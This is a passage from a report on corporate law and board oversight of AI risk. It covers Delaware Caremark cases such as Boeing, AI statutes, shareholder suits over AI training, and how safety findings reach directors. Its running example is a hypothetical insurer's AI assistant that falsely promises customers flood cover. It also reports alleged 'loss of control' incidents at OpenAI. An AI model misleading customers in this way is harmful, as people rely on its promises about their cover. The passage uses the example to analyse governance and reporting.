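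Section 172 also allows for a duty to consider creditors, who would include customers with unpaid claims. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *BTI v Sequana* (2022) that this duty applies when a company is insolvent or close to it, or when insolvent liquidation is probable. A real risk of insolvency later is not enough. This rule would therefore not require the directors of a healthy insurer running an 8% risk of ruin to consider its customers as creditors until it was probably too late to help them.

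For financial years starting in 2019 or later, large British companies must publish a statement explaining how their directors considered the matters listed in section 172. BCLP's *Government consultation on modernising corporate reporting* describes a proposal to abolish the statement, with responses due by 30 November 2026. Directors would still have to consider those matters, but outsiders would have less information about how they did so. Campaigners want stronger requirements instead, and Better Business Act's *Corporate governance reform isn’t optional, it’s how business builds resilience* calls for amending section 172 itself.

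On paper, public benefit corporations such as Anthropic do the most to protect outsiders, because Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Such a board could withdraw the insurer's assistant to protect other companies' customers without having to claim that this would raise the share price.

Those other people cannot enforce the balancing requirement, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of it. A balancing decision satisfies the statute if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a company worth $2 trillion, $2 million is one millionth of the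 shares, which is a small holding for a fund but far more than most people the company might harm could afford.

| Form | Whose interests guide directors | Who can enforce this duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Its own shareholders | The company or its shareholders |
| UK company under section 172 | Shareholders as a whole, with regard to others | The company, or a shareholder with a court's permission |
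| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people affected and a stated benefit | Shareholders above the ownership threshold |

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on the benefit it has promoted, using goals and standards its own board chose. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws say so. If a board wants outsiders to be able to check its balancing, the statute allows it to adopt such a bylaw and use an independent standard.

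### Whether companies neglect the long run

Later shareholders can suffer much as outsiders do. Someone who sells her shares in the insurer in year four keeps her dividends and avoids the year-five loss, which falls on the buyer. If the buyer had known about the defect, he would have paid less for the shares, and the seller would have borne part of the loss. She therefore passes on the whole loss only if the harm is hidden when she sells, and latent harm from an AI system is unusually hard to detect.

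Some evidence on whether companies in general sacrifice the long run comes from a survey of 401 financial executives in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005). Of these, 78% said they would give up economic value to report smoother earnings, though most would give up only a small amount. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

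A striking number of executives admitted they would make such cuts, but the survey didn't measure how often they do so or how much it costs. Some of that spending may also have been wasteful.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares investment by listed American companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industry, on the theory that private companies feel less pressure from share prices. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

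Short-termism would produce that last pattern, which makes the study more persuasive than a simple comparison of averages. But matching can't rule out other differences between listed and private companies, because companies choose whether to list. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies instead invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development. The result seems to depend heavily on which private companies are in the sample and what counts as investment.

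Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, questions more broadly whether stock markets force companies to neglect the future in *Missing the Target* (2022). If they did, research spending across the economy should have fallen as trading sped up, but it rose. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies whose profits were years away. Anthropic's listing fits his argument, since investors valued the company at about $2 trillion despite a recent quarterly loss and huge commitments to pay for computing capacity.

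Economy-wide figures can't rule out short-sightedness at individual companies, and a company willing to spend on distant growth may still be unwilling to spend on preventing distant harm. For example, a developer could plan its data centres ten years ahead but test its models for only two weeks. Roe argues, more usefully, that many problems blamed on short horizons are externalities. A factory whose owners planned for the next century would still pollute if the harm fell on other people. Similarly, if the insurer planned further ahead, it would consider its own loss in year five but not the $60 million a year its rivals spend on fraud.

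### Paying executives later

If executives' horizons are part of the problem, a board can change when it pays them. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found that growth in investment tended to slow when more of an executive's shares were about to vest, or become free to sell. Boards usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. The study can link the timing of pay to slower growth in investment, but it can't prove that the company should have invested more.

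Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, tested the remedy more directly. They examined 808 shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results and compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A company where 50.5% voted in favour is probably much like one where 49.5% did, so later differences between them are likely to result from the vote. Companies where the proposals passed rose in value, performed better in later years and invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and others.

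This is the best of these designs for showing cause and effect, but it measures the effect only at companies where the vote was close. The result might not hold where nearly all shareholders already trusted the board, or where a founder controls the vote. A higher share price also doesn't show that outsiders were better off.

The targets in an executive's pay award matter as much as the delay before it vests. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a share award for its chief executive, Elon Musk, that could be worth about $1 trillion. The shares vest after at least seven and a half years, far longer than usual. The product targets include ten million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, a million robotaxis in service and a million robots. These targets reward long-term growth in AI products, but the robotaxi target doesn't account for people the vehicles injure.

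After serious security breaches, Microsoft announced in 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their work on cybersecurity. A company that develops or deploys AI could tie bonuses to AI safety in the same way, though it would have to choose the measure carefully. If executives lose money for every incident they report, they may report fewer. A target for tests completed or faults fixed on time is less likely to discourage reporting.

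The insurer could hold back the bonus of the executive who runs the assistant until year six and cancel it if the defect appears. Suppose the bonus is $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. If the insurer pays it annually, she keeps it all even if the defect appears. Delaying the payment gives her a good reason to look for the defect and fix it early. But she still gains nothing by withdrawing the assistant, because she gets no bonus if the product never runs, and the plan can't leave her with less than that. Her liability is limited, like the shareholders'. To change her view of whether to run the assistant at all, the board would also have to pay her for a justified decision to stop it.

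## What the law requires of directors

If the assistant turned out to be defective and the insurer lost $6 billion, the insurer's shareholders would probably sue the directors who had kept it running. If the insurer were an ordinary Delaware corporation, the shareholders would probably lose. Delaware judges give directors a lot of freedom to take lawful risks and rarely hold them liable for failing to notice a problem. Directors have much less freedom when they know the company is breaking the law.

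### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court hearing a shareholder challenge to a business decision presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors stood to profit personally, the court doesn't consider whether the decision was wise. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) describes a case about a biotech company that had abandoned its plan to list on the stock market. A shareholder thought listing was the company's best path, but the judge held in June that disagreeing with a board is not enough to rebut the presumption of good faith.

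One reason for the rule is that judges know how a decision turned out, which the directors couldn't know when they made it. If a board approves a product with a 97% chance of success and it fails, the failure doesn't show that the board was wrong to approve it. The Delaware opinion *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) quotes an earlier ruling that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight," to say whether directors evaluated a risk properly. Another reason is that directors who could lose their savings over one bad product might refuse to approve any new ones.

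Directors have a duty of care, which covers how they reach a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had breached it by approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, with little information about what the company was worth. But directors breach this duty only through gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Since 1986, the state has also let companies use their charters to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A charter can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, as the law firm Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) points out, so shareholders who want money from directors usually have to prove one or the other.

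### How the duty of oversight developed

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but a company can also get into trouble over something its board never discussed. Under the duty of oversight, directors must therefore try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and then pay attention to those reports. Lawyers call a lawsuit alleging a bad-faith breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case.

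Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million to resolve accusations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued, saying its directors should have noticed. The judge, William Allen, thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that brought the company little more than promises of better supervision. But he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, and that "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make them liable.

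In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by fraudsters running a Ponzi scheme through its accounts. The directors won because they had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not warned them. The court said directors breach the duty if they knowingly fail to do their job, either by having no reporting system or by not monitoring the one they have. It also treated such a failure as disloyalty, so a company's charter can't excuse it.

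For years after that, judges dismissed almost every Caremark claim. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one continue. A listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell. Yet, as Beresford Booth recounts, the board had no committee responsible for it, no process for management to report on it and no record of having discussed it, while managers were receiving positive tests for listeria.

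*Marchand* encouraged more lawsuits. An oversight suit now follows virtually every corporate fiasco, according to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025). These suits are still very hard to win. Delaware judges have called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. But a claim that survives the first stage can be expensive, because judges' greater openness to these claims has given shareholders more leverage to negotiate a settlement, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors* (2023).

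### Boeing, before and after it had a safety committee

Boeing's directors have faced two Caremark claims, with different results. The first followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The court let the claim proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). The parties settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* calls this the largest settlement of an oversight case in Delaware. Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

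On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and had not put the bolts back. They closed the panel without recording the removal or having anyone inspect it, and nobody working on it that day had experience opening and closing door plugs.

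Shareholders sued again, this time arguing that the directors had received dozens of warnings and ignored them. The board had received a lot of information. It met at least every two months, and at every meeting it discussed aircraft safety and received an update from management on safety and quality. The chief aerospace safety officer reported to it twice a year. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Its papers covered known risks, recent incidents and their causes, the system for employees to raise concerns, and how much faulty work staff had to redo. The board's audit committee also received a yearly report on legal compliance.

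These reports described many problems at a Boeing factory, and the shareholders' list of what the board had been told ran to 95 pages. Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and was hiring in what one report called the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". Its supplier Spirit, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, was delivering defective parts. Workers left tools and debris inside aircraft, did jobs out of sequence and kept poor records, and some said that managers had retaliated against inspectors.

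Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Formally, she was deciding whether the shareholders could sue on Boeing's behalf. The claim belonged to Boeing, so they first had to ask its board to bring it, unless at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. The shareholders argued that the directors could not be impartial because they were likely to be found liable themselves. Zurn therefore had to consider how strong the claim was, assuming the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

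She found no red flags in the 95 pages. A red flag is a sign that the company is breaking the law or otherwise heading for serious harm, and it must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The directors must have seen it, and it must point to misconduct similar to what caused the harm.

Many of the reports concerned business risk, such as inexperienced workers and late parts. Zurn quotes an earlier case on how this differs from legal risk: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors must obey safety regulations, but they can reasonably disagree about how many aircraft to build with a new workforce, and a judge has no obvious way to pick the right number.

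Some reports did concern compliance. The audit committee's papers mentioned that the US Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said these were about missing records of removed parts, which was close to what went wrong with the door plug. But the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knew what the letters were about, so Zurn didn't count the letters and notices as red flags.

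The board also knew that workers were wrongly stamping manufacturing steps as complete. The 2023 compliance report said that the number of cases had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn noted that management had looked for the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions. She considered this a continuing risk that management was working on, and did not think the reports had shown that the board itself needed to act.

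Other warnings had no proven connection to the accident. Debris in an aircraft is dangerous, but it didn't cause the door plug to come off. Zurn thought the shareholders had found at most "yellow flags".

They also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. They compared this with a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted safety laws to save money. Zurn saw little resemblance, because Boeing's targets broke no law and the company had repeatedly delayed planned increases when it ran into difficulty.

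The hardest part of the ruling to accept is its treatment of the false stamps, because they were a known compliance problem that three years of effort had not reduced. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues think Zurn took a narrower view of red flags than judges had in other recent cases. They contrast her ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, whose directors allegedly let an illegal practice continue for a year and a half while the bank planned how to replace the revenue. The judge let that claim proceed because the delay suggested bad faith.

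The two rulings can be reconciled because Boeing's board seemed to be trying and failing to end the violations, while the Regions directors had allegedly chosen to keep earning money from theirs. A board whose AI product turns out to be illegal should expect a court to ask whether it was trying to end the violations or choosing to profit from them.

### How little this demands about unknown AI risks

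These cases support the argument that a Delaware board could leave a profitable AI system running for years, never ask what harm it might do, and face little risk of liability to its shareholders. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith. In practice, judges find bad faith when directors ignore a violation of law, and an unknown long-run risk isn't a violation of law.

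An oversight claim requires bad faith, and Zurn writes that even gross negligence is not enough. But a judge can infer bad faith from the record, as in *Marchand*, where the minutes showed no discussion of food safety. Executives are more exposed to liability than directors. They also owe a duty of oversight, at least within their own area of responsibility, and a charter can't excuse them from paying damages for gross negligence when the claim belongs to the company.

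Whether liability requires a violation of law is less certain. According to a 2022 ruling that Zurn quotes, no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. The ruling dismissed a case about SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. But the judge added that he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith about a business risk made them liable. Zurn repeats this in a footnote, and her own test for a red flag mentions serious corporate harm as well as illegality. But she also quotes a ruling that only obvious legal violations are enough.

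The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics paper *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that AI could plausibly provide the extreme case. It suggests that courts might consider how heavily a company relies on a system, how widespread the risk is and whether non-binding standards call for action. The voluntary White House accord that several AI developers signed in September 2026 might count as such a standard.

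A court could find bad faith in a decision to take a large risk, but the size of the risk would not be enough by itself. If an AI developer's safety team told the board that a new model would probably cause mass casualties, and the directors released it without discussion to meet a sales target, a judge could well see bad faith. But if the insurer's directors read the evidence, estimate a 3% chance of a ruinous defect and honestly decide the chance is worth taking, a Delaware court would very probably protect their decision, even though the previous chapters give good reasons to think it a bad one.

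Many harms that an AI system might cause would break existing laws, so the argument is weakest where it assumes that an unknown risk isn't a legal one. If the insurer's assistant promises flood cover that a policy excludes, the insurer may be misleading customers in breach of insurance or consumer protection law. The New Mexico jury that found against Meta applied an ordinary consumer protection law that wasn't written for recommendation algorithms. The insurer's directors aren't liable for false promises they know nothing about. But once staff have read 500 transcripts and reported ten such promises, the directors know about a specific legal problem and have to respond to it.

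Some harms might never become illegal. If a chatbot gradually makes teenagers lonelier, its developer may have broken no law, however strong the evidence becomes. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have little legal duty to weigh the teenagers' interests for their own sake. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh those interests, but the teenagers couldn't sue to enforce that duty.

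The law can also be uncertain. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) describes a ruling of 30 October about Illumina, a biotech company that completed a takeover despite a European Commission order to wait. The Commission fined it about €432 million, but a European court later decided that the Commission lacked jurisdiction over the deal. The Delaware judge held that completing the takeover had broken no valid European law, and that the directors had in any case made a good-faith business judgment after taking extensive legal advice. An AI developer's directors could make a similar defence if their lawyers had told them that a disputed way of training models was probably legal.

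There is a reasonable case for keeping the standard this high. Wuertz, Teti and Ma quote another Delaware judge, Lori Will, who warned that expanding Caremark claims could weaken the business judgment rule, and that weak suits drain money from the companies they are meant to help. Companies also face other controls, since customers can sue them, regulators can fine them and shareholders can vote out their directors. But shareholders can't use their votes to respond to a harm they don't know about, and much of the damage from an unknown AI risk may already have happened by the time customers sue.

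### Whether directors are safer not knowing

If directors are liable only for what they consciously ignore, a cynical director might ask for as little information as possible. The Boeing shareholders' argument would have given her a good reason to, because they compiled their list of warnings from the company's own reports. If the board had received fewer reports, the shareholders would have had less evidence.

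Zurn rejected the argument because of this danger. If nearly every report counted as a red flag, she writes, Boeing's thorough reporting could turn from "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She adds that updates on general risks may show that a reporting system is working. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues also present the records as a strong defence, although their firm represented Boeing and its directors. The two Boeing cases support their view, since the claim survived when the board had no regular safety reports and failed when it had many.

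This is a good answer to a director who wants no reporting system, but it is less convincing for one who has a system and is deciding whether to ask another question. The FAA's letters didn't count against Boeing's directors because the shareholders couldn't show that the directors knew what the letters were about. If a director had asked to read them and learned that Boeing was failing to record removed parts, the claim against her would have been stronger unless she then acted on what she learned. Directors who follow up on bad news take on a duty to act that colleagues who don't ask may avoid.

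Directors who don't know about a problem can still be liable under *Stone* if they consciously failed to monitor their reporting system and so prevented themselves from learning of it. If a director tells management not to send her the transcripts because she suspects what is in them, shareholders would have strong evidence that her failure to monitor was conscious.

AI can also keep bad news from reaching the board, because companies increasingly use it to screen complaints and look for signs of misconduct. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this doesn't change the bad-faith standard, since a board can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But directors can receive signs that the screening has failed. Suppose the insurer's AI system for sorting complaints reports fewer about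 the assistant each month while the insurance regulator receives more. The directors may not know what is wrong with the assistant, but they have a clear reason to stop relying on the sorting system.

Delaware law gives directors little reason to look for harms that nobody has identified, or to avoid looking. No decision requires an AI developer's board to commission a ten-year study of loneliness among its users, and a board that commissioned one would not be liable just because the findings were worrying. The directors would risk liability only if the study showed that the company was breaking the law and they let it continue. Following Debevoise's advice to record who is responsible for each serious risk and what they did about it would help such a board defend itself.

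### How statutes create compliance risks

A new law can turn a business decision into a legal obligation. Before California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, an AI developer that skipped a safety test was usually making a business decision. Now, a large developer that skips a test it promised in its published safety framework may be breaking the law. The business judgment rule would no longer protect directors who knowingly let the company break the law in this way.

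The main AI statutes apply to different companies and start at different times.

| Law | Whom it covers | Some of the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Developers and deployers | For deployers, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
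| California's frontier AI law | Developers, with the strictest duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU's rules for deployers of AI come closest to addressing the problem in this report's invented example, because they would require a company to suspend a system before anyone had proved it harmful. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, so they don't apply yet. They may never apply to the insurer's assistant. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but an assistant that explains flood cover probably isn't on it.

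California's law could make it harder for directors to remain ignorant of dangers. Large developers must give certain safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously within the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who receives a specific warning this way and does nothing will find it difficult to claim later that she was not told.

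These statutes mostly regulate what companies do about risk, and leave the legal position on much of the long-run harm itself unclear. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents can comply fully with California's law while its chatbot slowly harms its users. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, which would exclude years of gradual harm to millions of teenagers.

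Making a company's own promises binding also gives it a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises a demanding test takes on legal risk that it could mostly avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate testing." California limits this by requiring a framework to cover certain subjects, but the company still chooses much of the detail. Directors who approve a framework should therefore read it as a set of legal commitments, but should not remove everything that somebody could check.

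Older laws not written for AI can have the same effect. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain their written release before it collects their voiceprints. If a developer trains a model on recorded speech, whether it has those releases is a compliance question, however useful the recordings are.

### The lawsuits over AI so far

This Illinois law is central to a case against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 directors and officers on 11 November 2026. In his complaint, Rosen alleges that Google trained AI models on pirated collections of books, images and music, and took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without the speakers' permission. He calls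 this "an unlawful business strategy" and accuses the defendants of preferring to ask for forgiveness rather than approval. He wants damages paid to Alphabet and better oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

No court has tested these allegations, and the account of them comes only from the complaint. Rosen argues that earlier lawsuits against Google put the directors on notice, and Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, confirms that the case relies on red flags. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and Will held in the case that Wuertz and colleagues discuss that even a government investigation isn't a red flag by itself. Alphabet's directors could also argue that the law on training AI with copyrighted work is unsettled and that they accepted a legal risk in good faith, as Illumina's did. That defence would be harder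 to use for the voiceprints if the company clearly needed written releases and knew it didn't have them.

Other AI companies' directors face similar claims. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counted a suit against Apple's leaders in August as the fifth of its kind, after others involving NVIDIA, Microsoft and Adobe. Like Rosen's, the *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges breaches of copyright and the Illinois law. The Microsoft case followed a lawsuit by copyright holders against the company itself. The insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers wouldn't normally cover copyright infringement, but it may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI and D&O Exposure* (2026).

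Susana Kaszirer, a shareholder in DoubleVerify, which checks whether real people see online adverts, sued the company's directors and officers on 9 December 2025. Her *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2025) alleges that DoubleVerify could not reliably tell people from bots, and charged customers for adverts that only bots had seen. It also alleges that advertisers were moving to closed platforms such as Meta's, where the company's profitable AI service worked less well, and that the company told investors these problems might happen when they were already happening. Its shares fell by about 21%, 39% and 36% after three disappointing announcements between February 2024 and February 2025.

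These claims are also unproven. They include breach of duty but mainly concern what the company told investors. The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI-Related Disclosure Suit* (2025) notes that much of the complaint is about fraudsters' and competitors' use of AI, more than DoubleVerify's own. The suit is therefore a poor test of whether directors must oversee their own company's AI.

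Disclosure claims may well be a greater danger than oversight claims for directors whose AI is making money. A federal court let investors pursue claims that Boeing had misled them about safety, even though the oversight claim later failed in Delaware. In August 2026, a federal judge in New York let investors pursue part of a case alleging that CVS Health hid how much of its profitability came from using AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. A board can lawfully accept an uncertain risk from a profitable system and still expose the company to investor claims by misdescribing the risk or the profit.

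No court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about AI yet. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May that no Delaware court had ruled on one, and the Alphabet case is too recent to have produced a decision. For now, predictions of how judges will treat such a claim rely on cases from other industries, including ice cream, banking and aircraft manufacturing.

### Australia's duty of care

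Australian directors face a stricter test. Under section 180 of the Corporations Act, they must act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and ordinary carelessness can be a breach. Enforcement doesn't depend on shareholders, because the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a government regulator, can take directors to court and ask for financial penalties and bans on managing companies.

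ASIC relied on this duty in *ASIC v Bekier*, which it filed in December 2022 against Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive of the casino company Star Entertainment, and ten other former directors and executives. It alleged that they had not paid enough attention to the risks of money laundering and criminal connections in Star's business. Under section 180, ASIC had to show that the defendants had taken less care than a reasonable person would have, whereas a plaintiff in a Delaware oversight case would have had to show that they knew they were neglecting their duties.

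Australian courts decide what reasonable care required by weighing the foreseeable risk of harm to the company against the benefits it could reasonably have expected. This resembles the comparison behind the break-even probability, though judges don't usually put it in numbers. The insurer's directors would have to explain why they thought $250 million was worth the chance of a $6 billion loss.

Australia's business judgment rule protects directors who had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's interests. Directors there are also not liable for harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen. But a false promise of flood cover is easy to foresee. If the insurer's directors had never asked anyone to read the transcripts, an Australian court could find that careless,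 even if nobody had warned them.

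## What directors know and who checks it

Suppose the insurer's directors do ask someone to read the transcripts. An employee goes through 500 conversations and finds ten in which the assistant promised flood cover that the policy excluded. The board needs to know this, but her finding first has to pass through her manager, the team that runs the assistant, the risk department and the chief executive's office, and any of them can weaken it without lying.

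### How a safety finding gets lost

Everyone along the way has to summarise. Her ten transcripts become a paragraph, and the paragraph becomes a line in the risk report about "occasional inaccuracies on policy terms". The line is true, but a director who reads it won't realise that some customers wrongly believe their homes are covered.

An average can also hide faults concentrated in one type of conversation. Suppose 50 of the 500 conversations were about flooding, and the assistant made a false promise in 10 of those. Management could truthfully report that 98% of all conversations were free of the fault, even though it occurred in one in five conversations about flooding.

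The finding may also reach the board late. At a million conversations a year, a 2% fault rate produces about 20,000 false promises. If the finding misses one quarterly board meeting, the assistant makes about 5,000 more before the next. Someone may want a larger sample before telling the directors, but waiting is sensible only if the assistant stops answering flood questions in the meantime.

The executive who runs the assistant, and earns a $500,000 yearly bonus from it, knows the product best, so she will probably draft the passage about its faults. She may sincerely think that ten bad conversations don't deserve the board's time. California's allegations against OpenAI are much more serious. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according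 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are one side's claims, and the case has just begun.

The more times a finding is handed over, the less likely it is to reach the board intact. As a rough illustration, a finding with an 80% chance of surviving each of four handovers has only a 41% chance of surviving all of them (0.8^4). Adding a separate route with a 50% chance of success would raise the total to about 70%, provided the two routes fail independently. If the same executive edits the reports on both routes, the second route adds very little.

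### Other routes to the board

If a board names a committee to receive the finding, a few directors will have time to read it. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) compares how three large companies assigned oversight of AI in 2025. Meta made its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee responsible for AI and for young users' well-being. Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews management's policies on generative AI. At Lockheed Martin, the full board keeps the main responsibility, while separate committees look at AI in the accounts, AI in classified programmes and ethics training for the people who build AI.

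Lockheed's division makes sense because those jobs have little in common, but when a fault concerns two committees, neither may take it up. The insurer's false promises could go to the audit committee as a breach of consumer law or to a risk committee as a possible $6 billion loss. The board should decide in advance which committee will handle them. Either committee would still depend on what managers chose to send it, and even Boeing's regular safety reports to its board did not prevent the door-plug accident.

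Internal auditors, the employees who check whether a company's controls work, can reduce this dependence if they answer to the board. The insurer's audit committee could appoint the head of internal audit and set her budget and pay, so that the executive who runs the assistant couldn't edit her report. She could check that someone actually reads 500 transcripts a month and find out what management did about the ten bad ones.

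But auditors usually test a control against its written description. If the insurer's procedure tells reviewers to look for rudeness and wrong prices, auditors could conclude that the procedure works perfectly while the assistant keeps wrongly promising flood cover. The head of internal audit therefore needs permission to ask whether the company is looking for the right faults, and enough knowledge of AI and insurance to answer.

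A protected channel lets the employee who read the transcripts report a problem without going through her managers. California's frontier AI law already requires large developers to have one for certain safety staff. The channel works only if employees believe it is safe to use, and an anonymous reporter is easy to identify when only three people know about the fault.

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a developer has to protect its secrets. But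 whichever account is true, the firings may discourage the remaining staff from raising concerns. A board that wants people to use its reporting channel should review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, preferably before it takes effect.

An incident register is a single list of failures that records when each one began, when the company noticed it, who is responsible for it and whether it is fixed. It mainly helps the board see patterns in incidents that look minor one at a time. The gap between the start of a failure and its discovery also shows how well the company detects problems. Directors can choose a few entries themselves and ask for the original transcripts, so they don't have to rely on summaries.

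The register can't include what nobody noticed, and somebody has to decide what counts as an incident. If the product team files the ten false promises as "examples for improvement", the register stays empty. A growing list may mean that the assistant is getting worse or that more people are checking it, so directors need to know how many conversations were checked as well as how many incidents were found.

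### How many boards say they oversee AI

Few American companies tell investors that their boards oversee AI. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises investors on governance, used January 2026 data on 3,048 US companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 share indices. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI and 275 (9%) disclosed an AI policy.

The largest companies disclose more. Wenger's firm, Glass Lewis, which also advises investors on voting, read the 2025 proxy statements that S&P 100 companies sent shareholders before their annual meetings. It found that 54% disclosed board oversight of AI, usually by a committee, and 45% had an AI policy or clearly described principles for using it. Only 28% had both, so about 29% had neither.

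The two surveys are consistent with each other. If they had used the same test, the S&P 100 would account for 54 of ISS's 245 companies, and only about 6% of the others would disclose any oversight. Smaller companies may oversee AI less, or they may write shorter proxy statements.

ISS infers from the missing policies that most of these companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum". The evidence doesn't establish that, because a board can discuss AI every month without disclosing it. ISS also stresses that five industries, including technology and finance, account for nearly three-quarters of the boards that disclose oversight. That means little unless we know what share of all the companies belong to those industries.

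It is more dangerous for a director to make the opposite mistake and assume that a committee works because the company has disclosed it. For example, shareholders couldn't tell from Meta's 2025 proxy statement whether its committee for AI and young users had ever seen the internal documents about chatbots' romantic conversations with children.

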